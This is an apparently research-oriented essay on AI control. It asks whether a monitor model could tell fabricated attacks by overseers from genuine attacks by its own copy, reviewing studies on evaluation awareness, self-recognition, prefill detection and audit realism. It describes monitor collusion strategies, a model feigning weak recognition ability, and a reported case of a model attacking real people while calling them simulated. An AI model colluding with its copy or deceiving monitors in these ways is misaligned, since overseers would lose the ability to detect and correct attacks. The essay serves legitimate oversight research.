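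The analogy with cryptography has a weakness, however. A pseudorandom generator imitates fair coin tosses, whose distribution is known exactly. Its designers can therefore prove that no efficient test can distinguish its output from real tosses, assuming that certain problems are hard to solve. Nobody can write down the distribution of genuine attacks, so a similar proof isn't possible for fabricated ones.

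### Imitating something rarely seen

The GAN result assumes plenty of samples from the real distribution. This is realistic for human writing, but overseers may have no genuine attacks to study. Sadasivan and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with the kind of web text it had learned from, and estimated a smaller TV for each larger model. To estimate TV, they had to simplify the text drastically, replacing each word or piece of a word with one of five labels, but the trend is what one would expect when a more capable imitator has millions of pages to study.

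*Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2019) studies forgery as a game. A forger receives some real items and has to hand over a slightly larger set. A verifier, who knows the true distribution perfectly and has unlimited computing time, tries to tell whether the whole set is real. If there are k possible items, about √k real ones are enough for the forger to add one fake that gets past the verifier, while learning the distribution takes about k. With a million possible items, the forger needs roughly a thousand real ones, compared with a million to learn the distribution, leaving out constant factors.

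Roughly, the forger copies some of the real items and shuffles the set. A thousand random draws from a million equally likely possibilities already have about a 40% chance of containing an accidental repeat, so one more repeat doesn't stand out. If the verifier has seen the original items, the fake is obvious, and the forger again has to learn the distribution.

This is encouraging for overseers who have caught even a few genuine attacks, because they can replay one without understanding what makes it genuine. A monitor that evaluates one session at a time and has never had access to the original cannot recognise a faithful replay as a fake, as long as details such as dates still fit.

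Overseers can replay only the attacks they have caught, which are probably clumsier than the ones they missed. Fakes modelled on these could match their distribution perfectly and still differ from the attacks that matter most. A monitor could then report everything that resembles a caught attack and ignore the rest, and more samples of the same kind would not fix this.

The shortage affects the monitor too. To apply the formula p/(p + q), it needs information about what genuine attacks and fakes look like, and it may have no labelled examples of either. It might still have some information about p without examples, because p describes the behaviour of its own copy.

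### What a model could do with its own probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the text's likelihood, the probability that the model would have written exactly that text. The best discriminator needs only the ratio of p to q, and Price and colleagues point out that anyone who can read these probabilities for both models can compute that ratio exactly from the text's likelihood under each.

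Small differences in token probability compound over a long text. If each token of a 1,000-token text is on average 1% more probable under the working model than under the fabricator, the whole text is about 1.01^1000, or 21,000, times as probable under the working model. A monitor that could make this comparison would rarely mistake another model's writing for that of its own copy.

Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai showed in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?* (2022; NLP is natural language processing) that the connection also holds in the other direction. They measure how badly a model fits real text by its log-loss, the average of −log q(x) over a sample of real texts, which falls as the model gives those texts higher probability. Suppose a discriminator f, with scores from 0 to 1, rates the model's texts higher than real ones by an average margin of a. Multiplying the model's probability for each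 text by e^(−a·f(x)), then rescaling the total to 1, makes texts that f scores highly rarer and lowers the log-loss by at least a²/2. Conversely, if another model fits the real texts better, comparing the two models' probabilities gives a working discriminator.

Overseers could use this to repair their fakes. Each discriminator they find gives them a way to improve the fabricator, and since log-loss can't fall below zero, they can make only a limited number of improvements above any given size. After that, none of their discriminators can beat the fabricator by more than a small margin. This shows that removing a mark can take little more work than finding it. It is some of the best theoretical evidence against premise 5, which says that overseers can't remove marks as easily as the monitor reads them.

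The result requires discriminators that the overseers themselves have, so it doesn't cover a mark that only the monitor can recognize. It also requires a sample of real texts, and guarantees a match only to that sample. With five genuine attacks, the overseers might end up with a fabricator that repeats those five.

The fabricator also has to be flexible enough to use what the discriminator finds. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues illustrate this with a model of human ages in which only the maximum age can be adjusted and every age up to it is equally likely. To give the oldest living person, then 119, any probability, the model has to put about a sixth of humanity at 100 or over. This is obviously wrong, but the model can't correct it. Overseers who fill in a fixed template have a similar problem.

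A monitor would have difficulty knowing which probabilities to compare. It would need q, which depends on how the overseers make their fakes. Without q, it can only judge whether its copy would be likely to write the text, and a genuine attack may be unusual for its copy too. That likelihood also depends on everything the writer had in view. A model attacking of its own accord might have a goal or plan that appears nowhere in the transcript, and the monitor's probabilities for the same words would then differ from the attacker's. It is also unclear whether a model can consult its own probabilities for a text it is reading, even though it computes such probabilities whenever it writes.

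The company that runs the model can read these probabilities directly, which gives overseers an advantage over the monitor. According to Price and colleagues, this access also means that estimating TV takes far fewer queries. For texts of 1,000 tokens with 20 candidates for each token and an error of 0.1, their formulas give about 100,000 queries with access to the probabilities and about 2 billion with samples alone, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Overseers could therefore check how closely a fabricator's writing matches the working model's in any situation they can set up. That excludes the case where the model has privately decided to attack, because overseers don't know what would lead it to that decision.

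## Can current models tell staged situations from real ones?

Current models recognise most tests as tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They do much worse when researchers build a staged session from real material and give it an everyday task, though newer judge models still identify many of these sessions. Researchers measure evaluation awareness mainly because a model that recognises a safety test could behave well just because it is being tested.

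The same measurements are the best available evidence on premise 4, that staging leaves signs a monitor can detect, and on how hard those signs are to remove. But they all concern staged situations. None of these studies showed a model a fabricated attack attributed to its own copy, so they are weak evidence on whether a monitor would recognise its copy's work.

### How judges do on ordinary tests

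In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. Li and colleagues report that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent sessions. They started from the same design and assembled a newer set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The tests range from exam questions and coding problems to audits. The real transcripts include coding sessions that developers had published, public chats, and 13 sessions from a collection of agent misbehaviour, such as deleting data.

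A judge model reads a transcript and answers up to five two-choice questions about it. One question is whether the likely motive was to get a practical task done or to measure the model's performance. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test, so three out of five gives 0.6.

The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.80 and then 0.83, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.88 and 0.89, but its oldest model in the comparison was also its smallest, so size may explain some of that gain. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

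All twelve judges date from March 2026 or earlier, and later models may well be better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) excluded OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra from some simulated experiments because it noticed the simulation so often that they could not trust the results.

The scores also depend on how researchers phrase the question. Needham and colleagues picked five questions that suited GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues drew up a list of 20, tried every combination of up to five on a fifth of the transcripts, and kept the best combination for each judge. This raised the AUROC by as much as 0.08 for some judges and not at all for others.

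GPT-5.4's answers about the same transcripts depended on the question. The transcripts came from SWE-bench, a set of software problems, and GDPval, a set of office tasks. GPT-5.4 labeled at most 5% of them as tests when asked about motive, but more than 89% when asked whether they came from a benchmark or from real use. One GDPval task asked for a profit-and-loss model and included the line "We will also grade your final message." Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated that line as decisive, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work gets reviewed too.

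A monitor looking for fakes could use whichever question worked best. Overseers testing the monitor don't know which question that is, so they may underestimate how well it can spot fakes.

These results also depend on the monitor answering honestly. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without prompting, but they note that nobody has tested whether judges answer such questions truthfully. A monitor trying to protect its copy would have a reason to appear worse at recognizing staged situations than it is.

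A model's unprompted comments are an even poorer guide to whether it can tell staged situations from real ones. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 very rarely wrote that it might be in a test, at least in the reasoning they could read. But when they showed it the same kind of staged transcript next to a real one, it picked out the staged one 99% of the time.

Some of these high scores reflect crude tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 classify sessions from standard test collections and from real ChatGPT use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the test sessions as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. People usually write such tests to measure skill and have little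 reason to disguise them.

Audits with the tool Petri are closer to a fabricated attack, because the auditor tries to make the session look real. They were the hardest to recognise as tests among the 13 benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared. Even so, depending on the question, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 94 to 98% of them as tests, and Opus 4.6 identified 78 to 96%. GPT-5.4 ranged from 38 to 90%.

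### Tells in the environment and tells in the task

Overseers have more freedom to remove a tell that comes from the simulated environment than one that comes from the task itself. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which describes an update to the auditing tool, gives examples of both. Environment tells include a user who behaves implausibly, tool results that contradict each other, and an obviously planted temptation. Better staging can remove these. Task tells include unusual authority, access to sensitive information and conflicting goals. An auditor often has to keep those because they might provoke the misbehaviour under study.

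To reduce signs that the environment was staged, Anthropic added a filter that sends the auditor's implausible moves back for rewriting, and its staff revised the scenarios by hand. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%.

The changes tended to move temptations later in the session and surround them with routine work, and as a side effect, some models missed them altogether. Overseers could have similar trouble if they bury a fabricated attack in a long, dull session. An honest monitor might overlook the attack, and the overseers could not easily tell whether it had missed the attack or deliberately stayed silent.

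Kissane and colleagues got a larger improvement by giving the auditor real materials. Their audits looked for reward hacking, which here means cheating to pass a software test. A user asks a coding agent to repair a program without changing the tests, but no repair can pass one of them. The realism win rate was 4.6% when the auditor invented everything itself and 32.8% when it could copy from a library of real instructions, tool definitions and codebases. Both figures are averages over 50 audits across five scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge.

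The researchers also examined which signs of staging the judge cited in one scenario. With real materials, it objected much less often that the session was "too clean", and less often to unrealistic users or artificial pressure. It objected slightly more often to inconsistent tool results, probably because a more complicated environment is harder for the auditor to keep track of. Using real materials therefore introduced a new sign of staging, as supporters of premise 5 would expect, but it also reduced several others.

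Real materials helped little in a higher-stakes scenario, where most of the suspicion came from the task itself. In this scenario, a coding agent learns that its operators are about to shut it down and replace it, and it has a chance to stop them. The win rate was near 0% even with the library. Rewriting the scenario in more realistic detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

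A companion study, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, tried to make the simulated user's messages more realistic. The researchers gave the auditor a model that imitates messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They used it in audits for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When the judge saw only the opening message, the win rate rose from 23% to 47%, close to chance. But whole audits became no more convincing. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts instead of 21%, but still often cited harmful subject matter and conversations that developed too neatly.

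Overseers can't check a fabricated attack one message at a time, because each message may seem real even when the order of events shows that the session is staged.

The same researchers tried to train a message writer against a discriminator, as in a GAN, but the training was unstable and never converged. They gave up quickly, partly because their other methods already produced convincing messages, and they think the approach could work with more effort. Training a generator against a discriminator may therefore not go as smoothly with language models as it does in theory.

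### Everyday tasks in a convincing environment

To test whether models can spot a staged session from its environment alone, researchers need staged and real sessions with the same kinds of task. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* used real sessions in which the institute's staff had worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model summarised the task in each session, and an auditor staged those tasks in an environment that closely copied Claude Code's instructions and tools. Most of the models asked to pick the staged session from a pair did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

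The same environment did not disguise sabotage scenarios, in which a model helps with safety research at an AI company and has opportunities to spoil it. Every judge found these more test-like than the real sessions, and the judges often cited the high stakes in their reasoning. Models can therefore suspect a test because of what the user wants, even when they notice nothing wrong with the surroundings.

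The near-chance result on everyday tasks is the most encouraging here for anyone making fakes, but it may not hold for newer judges. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had an auditor restage each session, and asked judges to compare the staged version with the original. They tried several improvements, including having the target model criticise the staging and running it inside the real Claude Code software. No single improvement raised the staged sessions' win rate to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

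These judges were newer than the institute's, but they also had an easier comparison. With two versions of the same job side by side, a judge can look for small differences that it would miss between unrelated jobs. This may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. A monitor would rarely have such a pair.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found large differences between judges on ordinary audits. In one experiment, each model judged audits of itself against real transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook the staged transcript for the real one 66% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 12% and Opus 4.7 3%. Running the target inside real agent software raised this error rate in coding audits from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Staging that often fools one model may therefore rarely fool a stronger one, so overseers should test it with the monitor they plan to use.

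### How far to trust the win rates

Coming second in a pair helps staged transcripts more with some judges than with others. Menon found an advantage of only 7 to 9 percentage points with Opus 4.5 as the judge, against 30 to 43 with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but that it reflected "a genuine research implementation" when it came second. Researchers can average out this bias by showing the judge every pair in both orders.

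That does not resolve the conflict with separate scoring, which implied a win rate of 0%. But the experiment was small, and a judge might have separated the transcripts partly by type, because the staged ones were coding-agent sessions and the real ones were technical conversations from WildChat. Separate scores don't always distinguish staged transcripts from real ones so clearly. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts one at a time, it confidently labelled some real coding sessions as tests.

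Menon's results show that 32.8% is not a general measure of how convincing sessions with real materials are. In a pilot with such sessions, this time about shutdown and scheming, Opus 4.5 made 50 comparisons and never mistook the staged session for the real one, even when the staged session was in the favoured second place. The improvement that Kissane and colleagues reported is better supported than its exact size, because they also saw it in separate ratings and in how often the target remarked on being in a test.

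It is also unclear what win rate a good fake should reach. A target of 50% is right only if a real session of the same kind would also score 50%. Harmful real chats tend to lose against ordinary real sessions, so even a perfect imitation of one would score below 50% against them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* therefore compares the win rate of each staged continuation with that of the real session it started from.

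There is hardly any real material to compare with the shutdown scenario, so nobody knows what a genuine case would score or how far 19.3% falls short of it.

### Real sessions that look like tests

Judges also label real sessions as tests. GPT-5.2 did this with about one in 19 ordinary ChatGPT conversations. These errors were largely understandable. Williams and colleagues report that many of the conversations involved people trying out what the model could do or asking for help with school assignments, which resemble tests.

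Telling a model that it is in real use does not remove its suspicion that it is being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose standing instructions said they were in real use still gave a 15 to 55% probability that they were in a test. Without standing instructions, they gave similar or higher probabilities. A company therefore can't make its fabricated attacks convincing just by telling the monitor that everything it reads is real.

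Harmful content makes the judge more likely to mistake a real chat for the test. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* compares what the judge cited when it was right and when it was wrong. When it was right, it cited harmful content, a neat storyline and an unrealistic user. When it wrongly picked a real chat, it often cited harmful content but seldom the other two. A neat storyline is therefore good evidence of staging, at least in these chats, whereas harmful content misleads the judge. Overseers with limited time should work on the storyline first.

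Models seldom say unprompted that they might be in a test. When Kissane and colleagues sent real harmful requests to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the models mentioned this possibility in only about 1% of cases. They expressed much more suspicion when asked.

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made a similar error about its own situation. During a cybersecurity test it tried to attack real people who had no part in the test, and it wrote in its reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often reached this conclusion on invalid grounds. For example, it inferred that a software maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, which a human who uses such assistants would also have. Every model the researchers questioned gave clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated, but the researchers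 found no clearly invalid arguments that he was real.

In replays, the researchers added evidence that the people were real. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it often said that an attack would harm real people, but it continued the attack when they let it resume the task. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it finish the job. A model's written statement that something is staged is therefore uncertain evidence of what it would conclude if it weighed the facts. The same caution applies when a monitor says it did not report an attack because the attack was a test.

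### What happens when the monitor meets a genuine attack

A monitor might mistake a genuine attack by its copy for a staged one. If the monitor wants to shield its copy, this mistake helps the overseers, because the monitor reports any attack it believes they planted. The mistake is more dangerous if the monitor has no such motive, because it may let the attack pass, thinking nothing real is at stake. Overseers can reduce that risk by telling the monitor to report harmful actions whether or not they look staged.

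If a monitor that shields its copy makes the opposite mistake and takes a fabricated attack for a genuine one, it stays silent to protect the copy. The overseers then see the missed attack in its score, which exposes the monitor.

Suppose such a monitor believes 95% of fabricated attacks and 40% of genuine ones are staged, and reports only those. The overseers see it catch 95% of the attacks they planted, but it lets 60% of genuine attacks through. If harmful content made it so suspicious that it believed 90% of genuine attacks were staged, it would let only 10% through. A general tendency to suspect a test would therefore make this kind of collusion much harder.

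No study has measured how often a monitor would mistake genuine attacks for staged ones. The 5.38% from ChatGPT traffic is a poor substitute because it comes mostly from harmless conversations, where a monitor has nothing to conceal. The real harmful chats are a better guide and suggest a much higher figure, but they involve a person asking for something harmful, whereas in a genuine attack the model does harm without being asked.

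If a monitor had information about its tendency to classify harmful sessions as tests, it might also correct for this bias by ignoring the harm and using other clues, such as contradictory tool results or an overly neat storyline. The useful measurement would therefore be the AUROC on harmful sessions alone, half of them staged and half real. EvalDetectBench has only 13 transcripts from its collection of agent misbehaviour, which is too few for a precise estimate.

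A monitor's job may be harder than a judge's. A judge in a paired comparison picks which one of two transcripts is staged, while a monitor has to find fabricated attacks without being told how many to expect. Many signs that an environment is staged come from invented users and tool results, and overseers who insert an attack into a real session have to invent far fewer of these.

The monitor's job could be easier in another respect. When a model judges an audit of itself, its copy really did produce the behaviour it reads, but someone else may have written the harmful action in a fabricated attack. If a monitor can recognise that its copy would not have acted that way, it has a clue that the judges in these experiments did not have.

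## Can a model recognise what a copy of itself would write?

Models are poor at recognising whether they wrote a finished text. Some recent ones are much better at detecting when someone has inserted text into their own turn of a conversation. Premise 2 requires an ability between these two, because a monitor reads another copy's session and has to judge whether that copy would have acted this way.

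### Finished text

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could identify their own writing. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, from prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all the texts. In one task it said whether it had written each text, and in the other it picked the writer from a list of all ten models.

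Only a tenth of the texts were a given model's own, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was lower, at 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. When they picked from the list, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as the 10% expected from guessing.

The models seemed to guess by reputation more than style. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94% of the guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones. In their reasoning, the models often linked good writing with these well-known names. GPT-5 sometimes ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 "isn't released yet".

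These results are evidence that models can't easily recognise their own writing, but yes-or-no answers can hide a weaker ability. GPT-5 explained one "no" by saying that it shouldn't claim a text without being certain. A model this cautious might still find its own texts slightly more familiar than other models' texts. Accuracy on yes-or-no answers would miss this difference, but graded ratings scored by AUROC would reveal it.

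*Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several earlier studies in which models could pick out their own text from a pair. This ability mostly disappears when the model sees a single text. In the paper's own tests of three small open models, average accuracy on single texts was 39% to 49%, while guessing gives 50%. By contrast, Menon found that Claude judges recognised staged sessions better one at a time. A monitor usually reads one session at a time, so the single-text result is more relevant to whether it can recognise authorship.

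A score far below 50% suggests that the model detects some difference between the texts but labels them the wrong way round. Qwen3-8B was right only 33% of the time when the other texts came from ChatGPT, so reversing all its answers would have made it right 67% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also recorded each model's internal activity as it read texts from known sources, then used those recordings to classify texts. This raised average accuracy to between 66% and 88%. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about where a text came from that their answers don't reflect. This may be ordinary information about style, though, and another model's internal activity might separate the same texts equally well. A monitor would also lack the labelled examples this method needs.

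### Words in a model's own turn

Developers can place text that a model did not write, called a prefill, in the model's turn and let the model continue from there. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such text.

A model may object to inserted text because the text is harmful, without realising that somebody else put it there. The researchers therefore used questions about harmless preferences, such as tea or coffee. They had GPT-5 write 1,527 of these questions, each in seven wordings, and kept only those that the model under test answered the same way every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 of these stable preferences. Eight models had enough of them to be included.

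The researchers then inserted text arguing for the option that the model did not prefer. They put it in one of three places:

- in the model's reasoning, which broke off mid-sentence
- in roughly the first 25 words of its answer
- in a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final answer.

After the model responded, the researchers asked it whether it had written all the earlier text attributed to it. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, on which guessing gives 50%. This is the average of how often a model detects an insertion and how often it correctly recognises an untouched conversation as its own.

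Opus 4.5 scored 55% to 68%. It caught 34% of the altered reasoning, 35% of the altered openings and 9% of the altered replies. It never flagged its own text as altered, but this is weak evidence of recognition because it also accepted most insertions as its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 89% of altered reasoning and 66% of altered openings, with false alarms in at most 4% of untouched conversations. Four of the eight models caught almost nothing.

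These scores probably understate what the models can do, because the researchers required an immediate answer. With the strongest prompting they tried, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the altered reasoning. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, however, because when Opus 4.5 explained these catches, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time, mainly a visible marker around the reasoning. Opus 4.5 rarely shows such a marker when it answers a casual question. The researchers had to use one because outsiders can't write into the hidden reasoning of closed models.

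The altered replies had no such marker, so they are better evidence. Letting Opus 4.5 reason, or explaining to it how insertions work, raised its balanced accuracy on these replies from near chance to about 70%. More than two thirds of its explanations cited a voice that did not sound like its own, and half cited a contradiction between the earlier reply and its final answer.

In these main results, a copy of the model under test had written the inserted text on request. So when Opus 4.5 disowned a passage, it had detected a departure from its usual way of answering rather than a different author.

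### Style and preference

Wang and colleagues distinguish detection, where a model says that text is not its own, from resistance, where it drifts back to its own view. A model can resist without detecting anything. In one case, the researchers started an answer for Opus 4.5 with praise for colour-coded folders. The model finished the sentence, then wrote that it would lean towards text labels.

The researchers varied two features of the inserted text to find out what affects detection and resistance. The text argued either for or against the model's stable preference, and in some trials another model had rephrased it while keeping the same arguments. For Opus 4.5, rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by about 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 20% to 54%. Arguing against the model's preference multiplied those odds by only 1.7, but it multiplied the odds of resistance by about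 32. Rephrasing made little or no difference to resistance.

The other Claude models showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Flash did not, because its detection rate for insertions depended on the direction of the argument but not on rephrasing. Style had almost no effect on some models' judgments. When the researchers rewrote the insertions in the dialect of a 17th-century pirate, Opus 4.5 classified 93% of them as not its own, whereas DeepSeek V3 accepted them all.

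This casts some doubt on premise 2. Overseers would find it hardest to imitate the working model's sense of which harms are worth the risk, which is closer to a preference than a style. The Claude models mostly detected insertions by their wording, which is easier to copy. Many attacks also consist largely of commands, which leave less room for personal style than a paragraph about folders does.

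Imitation worked in this experiment when the researchers gave the model writing the insertions five examples of its own ordinary answers. Opus 4.5 then caught 6% of the altered reasoning and none of the altered openings or replies. Sonnet 4.5's catch rate for altered reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. But these were short passages about everyday preferences, and a session of several hundred steps would be harder to imitate.

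Harmful content did not help detection either. The researchers repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking. Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the altered reasoning, up from 49%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the alterations fell from 67% to 53%. It treated the objectionable text as its own mistake or blamed a leading question, and almost never said that someone else had written it. These questions are closer to a real attack than questions about tea or coffee, but still far from an attack carried out with tools.

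### Long sessions

Opus 4.5 looked much better at recognising text it had not written when Wang and colleagues gave it whole sessions of serious misbehaviour. The 500 sessions showed agents doing things such as copying a model's weights to an outside computer, sabotaging research or opening data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written them, and another model had checked them for realism over several rounds. The researchers cut each session off near the end, had the model under test continue it, and asked whether it had written the earlier messages. In 88% of the sessions, Opus 4.5 said it had not.

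Sessions in which Opus 4.5 really misbehaved are hard to obtain, so the experiment included none, and nobody knows how many of those it would also have disowned. A model that denied every harmful action would score 100% on this test without being able to tell its own attacks from anyone else's. A monitor that did the same would mistake genuine attacks for fabricated ones. That mistake helps overseers when the monitor wants to shield its copy.

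The researchers did have genuine samples for harmless work. Six models each repaired software, carried out simulated office tasks and held ordinary chats, and then judged whether they had produced a given session. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80% on software sessions but 52% on chats. GPT-5.2 had the opposite pattern, with 41% on software and 74% on chats. Opus 4.6 went from 54% to 86% on software when the question was reworded to explain how insertions work and what signs to look for.

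When a Claude model was the judge, the researchers left out sessions by other Claude models, which they considered nearly identical to its own. Overseers would find those sessions the most useful, since a closely related model is an obvious choice for writing convincing fakes. The scores therefore show at most that a Claude model can tell its own work from that of another company's model.

Some of the apparent recognition came from hidden tags rather than from the writing itself. The software that reloaded saved sessions had attached a tag containing a long coded string to GPT-5.2's messages. People who viewed the sessions in the usual way could not see the tags, but the judging model, Opus 4.5, received them and cited them as evidence that it had not written the messages. Removing the tags shifted its answers on chats by 24 percentage points. Overseers could also overlook hidden text like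 this, so they need to inspect exactly what the monitor receives, not only what appears on their own screens.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to say that a software session was theirs if the repair had worked. Gemini wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process," about a successful session by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 made the opposite error and denied that most of its successful repairs were its own. A monitor biased towards claiming successful work might attribute skilful attacks to its copy and bungled ones to the overseers, regardless of who wrote them.

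In a more tightly controlled test, 14 models read the same 198 conversations. In some of them, the researchers had replaced one reply with another model's. Opus 4.6 was best at detecting this, with an AUROC of 0.80. But the conversations came from public collections, so the models were checking whether one reply matched the others, not whether it matched their own writing. When the researchers told the models to continue the conversation without asking about tampering, every model mentioned it less than 1% of the time.

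### What the writer has and a later reader lacks

A model partway through an answer can draw on more than the text so far. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The model had largely settled on a topic before it produced the first word. When the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is" and then asked whether anyone had done so, it tended to answer yes.

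To find out how the model detected the insertion, the researchers changed its internal record of the request. As a language model reads, it stores information about each word and uses it later. The researchers replaced the stored information for the open request with that for "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The model then accepted the haggis opening as its own. In the five subject areas they tested, the probability of reporting an insertion started between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap, it fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. A swap in the other direction could make the model deny writing an answer it had chosen freely.

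*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1. When Lindsey inserted an out-of-place reply, the word "bread", the model called it an accident. When he also planted the internal pattern for "bread" before the reply, the model said it had meant to write the word. Lindsey stresses that this kind of introspection fails more often than it works.

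In both cases, the model seems to compare what it wrote with what it had been about to write. A monitor does not inherit its copy's stored information and has to build its own while reading the session. Because it reads under different instructions, with the session presented as a document to judge, it may not form the same intention. If the copy planned an attack in reasoning that the transcript leaves out, the monitor also cannot recover that plan from the text. The monitor might therefore be unable to identify a planted action that the copy could have distinguished from its own at the time.

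A monitor also lacks the label that marks a message as the model's own. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 25 open models prepared text that none of the models had written. They labelled the same text as the model's own message, a user's message or a system message, which is where developers put standing instructions. Seven models claimed to have written the text at least 10 percentage points more often when it was labelled as their own than under either other label. Qwen3.8-27B gave a probability of 0.77 that it was the writer when the text had its label and at most 0.07 when it did not.

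The researchers traced these claims to an internal mark that depended on the label. In the six models they edited, removing the mark mostly or entirely eliminated the claims, and adding it to a user's message made the model more likely to claim that message. The models were relying on the conversation's record of who had spoken, which overseers control. When overseers give a monitor a session to review, the copy's messages normally appear in a document, without the label that would identify them as the monitor's own.

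One kind of recognition also occurs outside the model's own turn. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, or how widely a model spreads its predictions for the next word or piece of a word. Entropy is 0 when the model gives one option all the probability and about 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two. They gave five open models their own and one another's answers to 20 prompts, and each model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. Llama's entropy was lower on its own answers even when they appeared as a user's message or without any label, although the gap was largest when they appeared in its own turn.

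The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. Today's monitors are probably much larger, so they may react more strongly to their own writing. However, the prompts were simple, and nobody has measured the effect in agent sessions, where a model's own words alternate with files and tool results.

Llama did not seem to use this signal when it reported insertions. The researchers split the effect of their swap into a part tied to entropy and surprise and a part containing everything else, and only the second part changed Llama's answer. This result is relevant to whether a model can consult its own probabilities for a text it is reading. Llama's predictions clearly changed when it read its own writing, but its explicit judgement about insertions relied on something else. Such a signal might still influence a monitor's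 decision to report an action, even if the monitor could not identify who had written the text.

### Do judges treat their own family's work differently?

The six judges in *EvalDetectBench*, by Li and colleagues, rated sessions from their own model family about as test-like as those from other families, although the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. If models easily recognised their own work, one might expect them to rate it differently.

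If models recognise their own writing, particular judges should respond differently to particular writers. These pairings of judge and writer explained only 3.2% of the variation, and that figure also includes any other reaction specific to a pairing, such as a judge's bias against another model's style. Differences in how suspicious judges were overall explained 27%.

The researchers then removed up to nine messages from the end of each session and had the judge write replacements. The original writer's identity still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation, with no steady decline as the judge replaced more messages. A writer's influence therefore runs through the whole session. Judges from every company reacted to it in much the same way, so overseers could use almost any capable model to look for the same marks. That weakens premise 5, at least for marks of this kind.

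This evidence is indirect, because the judges were asked about tests, not authorship. A judge might recognise its own work and see no reason to rate it as less test-like. In one comparison, the judges may have favoured their own writing. The researchers cut sessions to the user's first message and a single reply. Average scores were between 0.57 and 0.72 when the original model had written the reply, and between 0.39 and 0.49 when the judge had. But the judges wrote their replies without the tools the original agents had, which may explain the difference.

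In the experiment by Kissane and colleagues, swapping the model under test made little difference to the judges, which is consistent with the main result. The two judges differed greatly in how well they spotted staging, whichever model was under test. But the same auditor, Sonnet 4.5, had staged all twenty sessions, so both judges could rely on flaws in the staging. A monitor could also rely on such flaws if overseers had invented an attack from start to finish. It would need to know its copy's habits mainly when the attack was fabricated but the rest of the session was real.

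## Does it help to have the suspect model write the fakes?

If an instance of the working model writes the fabricated attacks, they have the same author as genuine ones, so the monitor can't use its copy's writing habits to tell the two apart. The fakes also reflect the model's own judgement of which harms are worth the risk, which an outsider would find hardest to imitate. Each new model can write the fakes for its own monitor, so overseers never need a fabricator stronger than the suspect.

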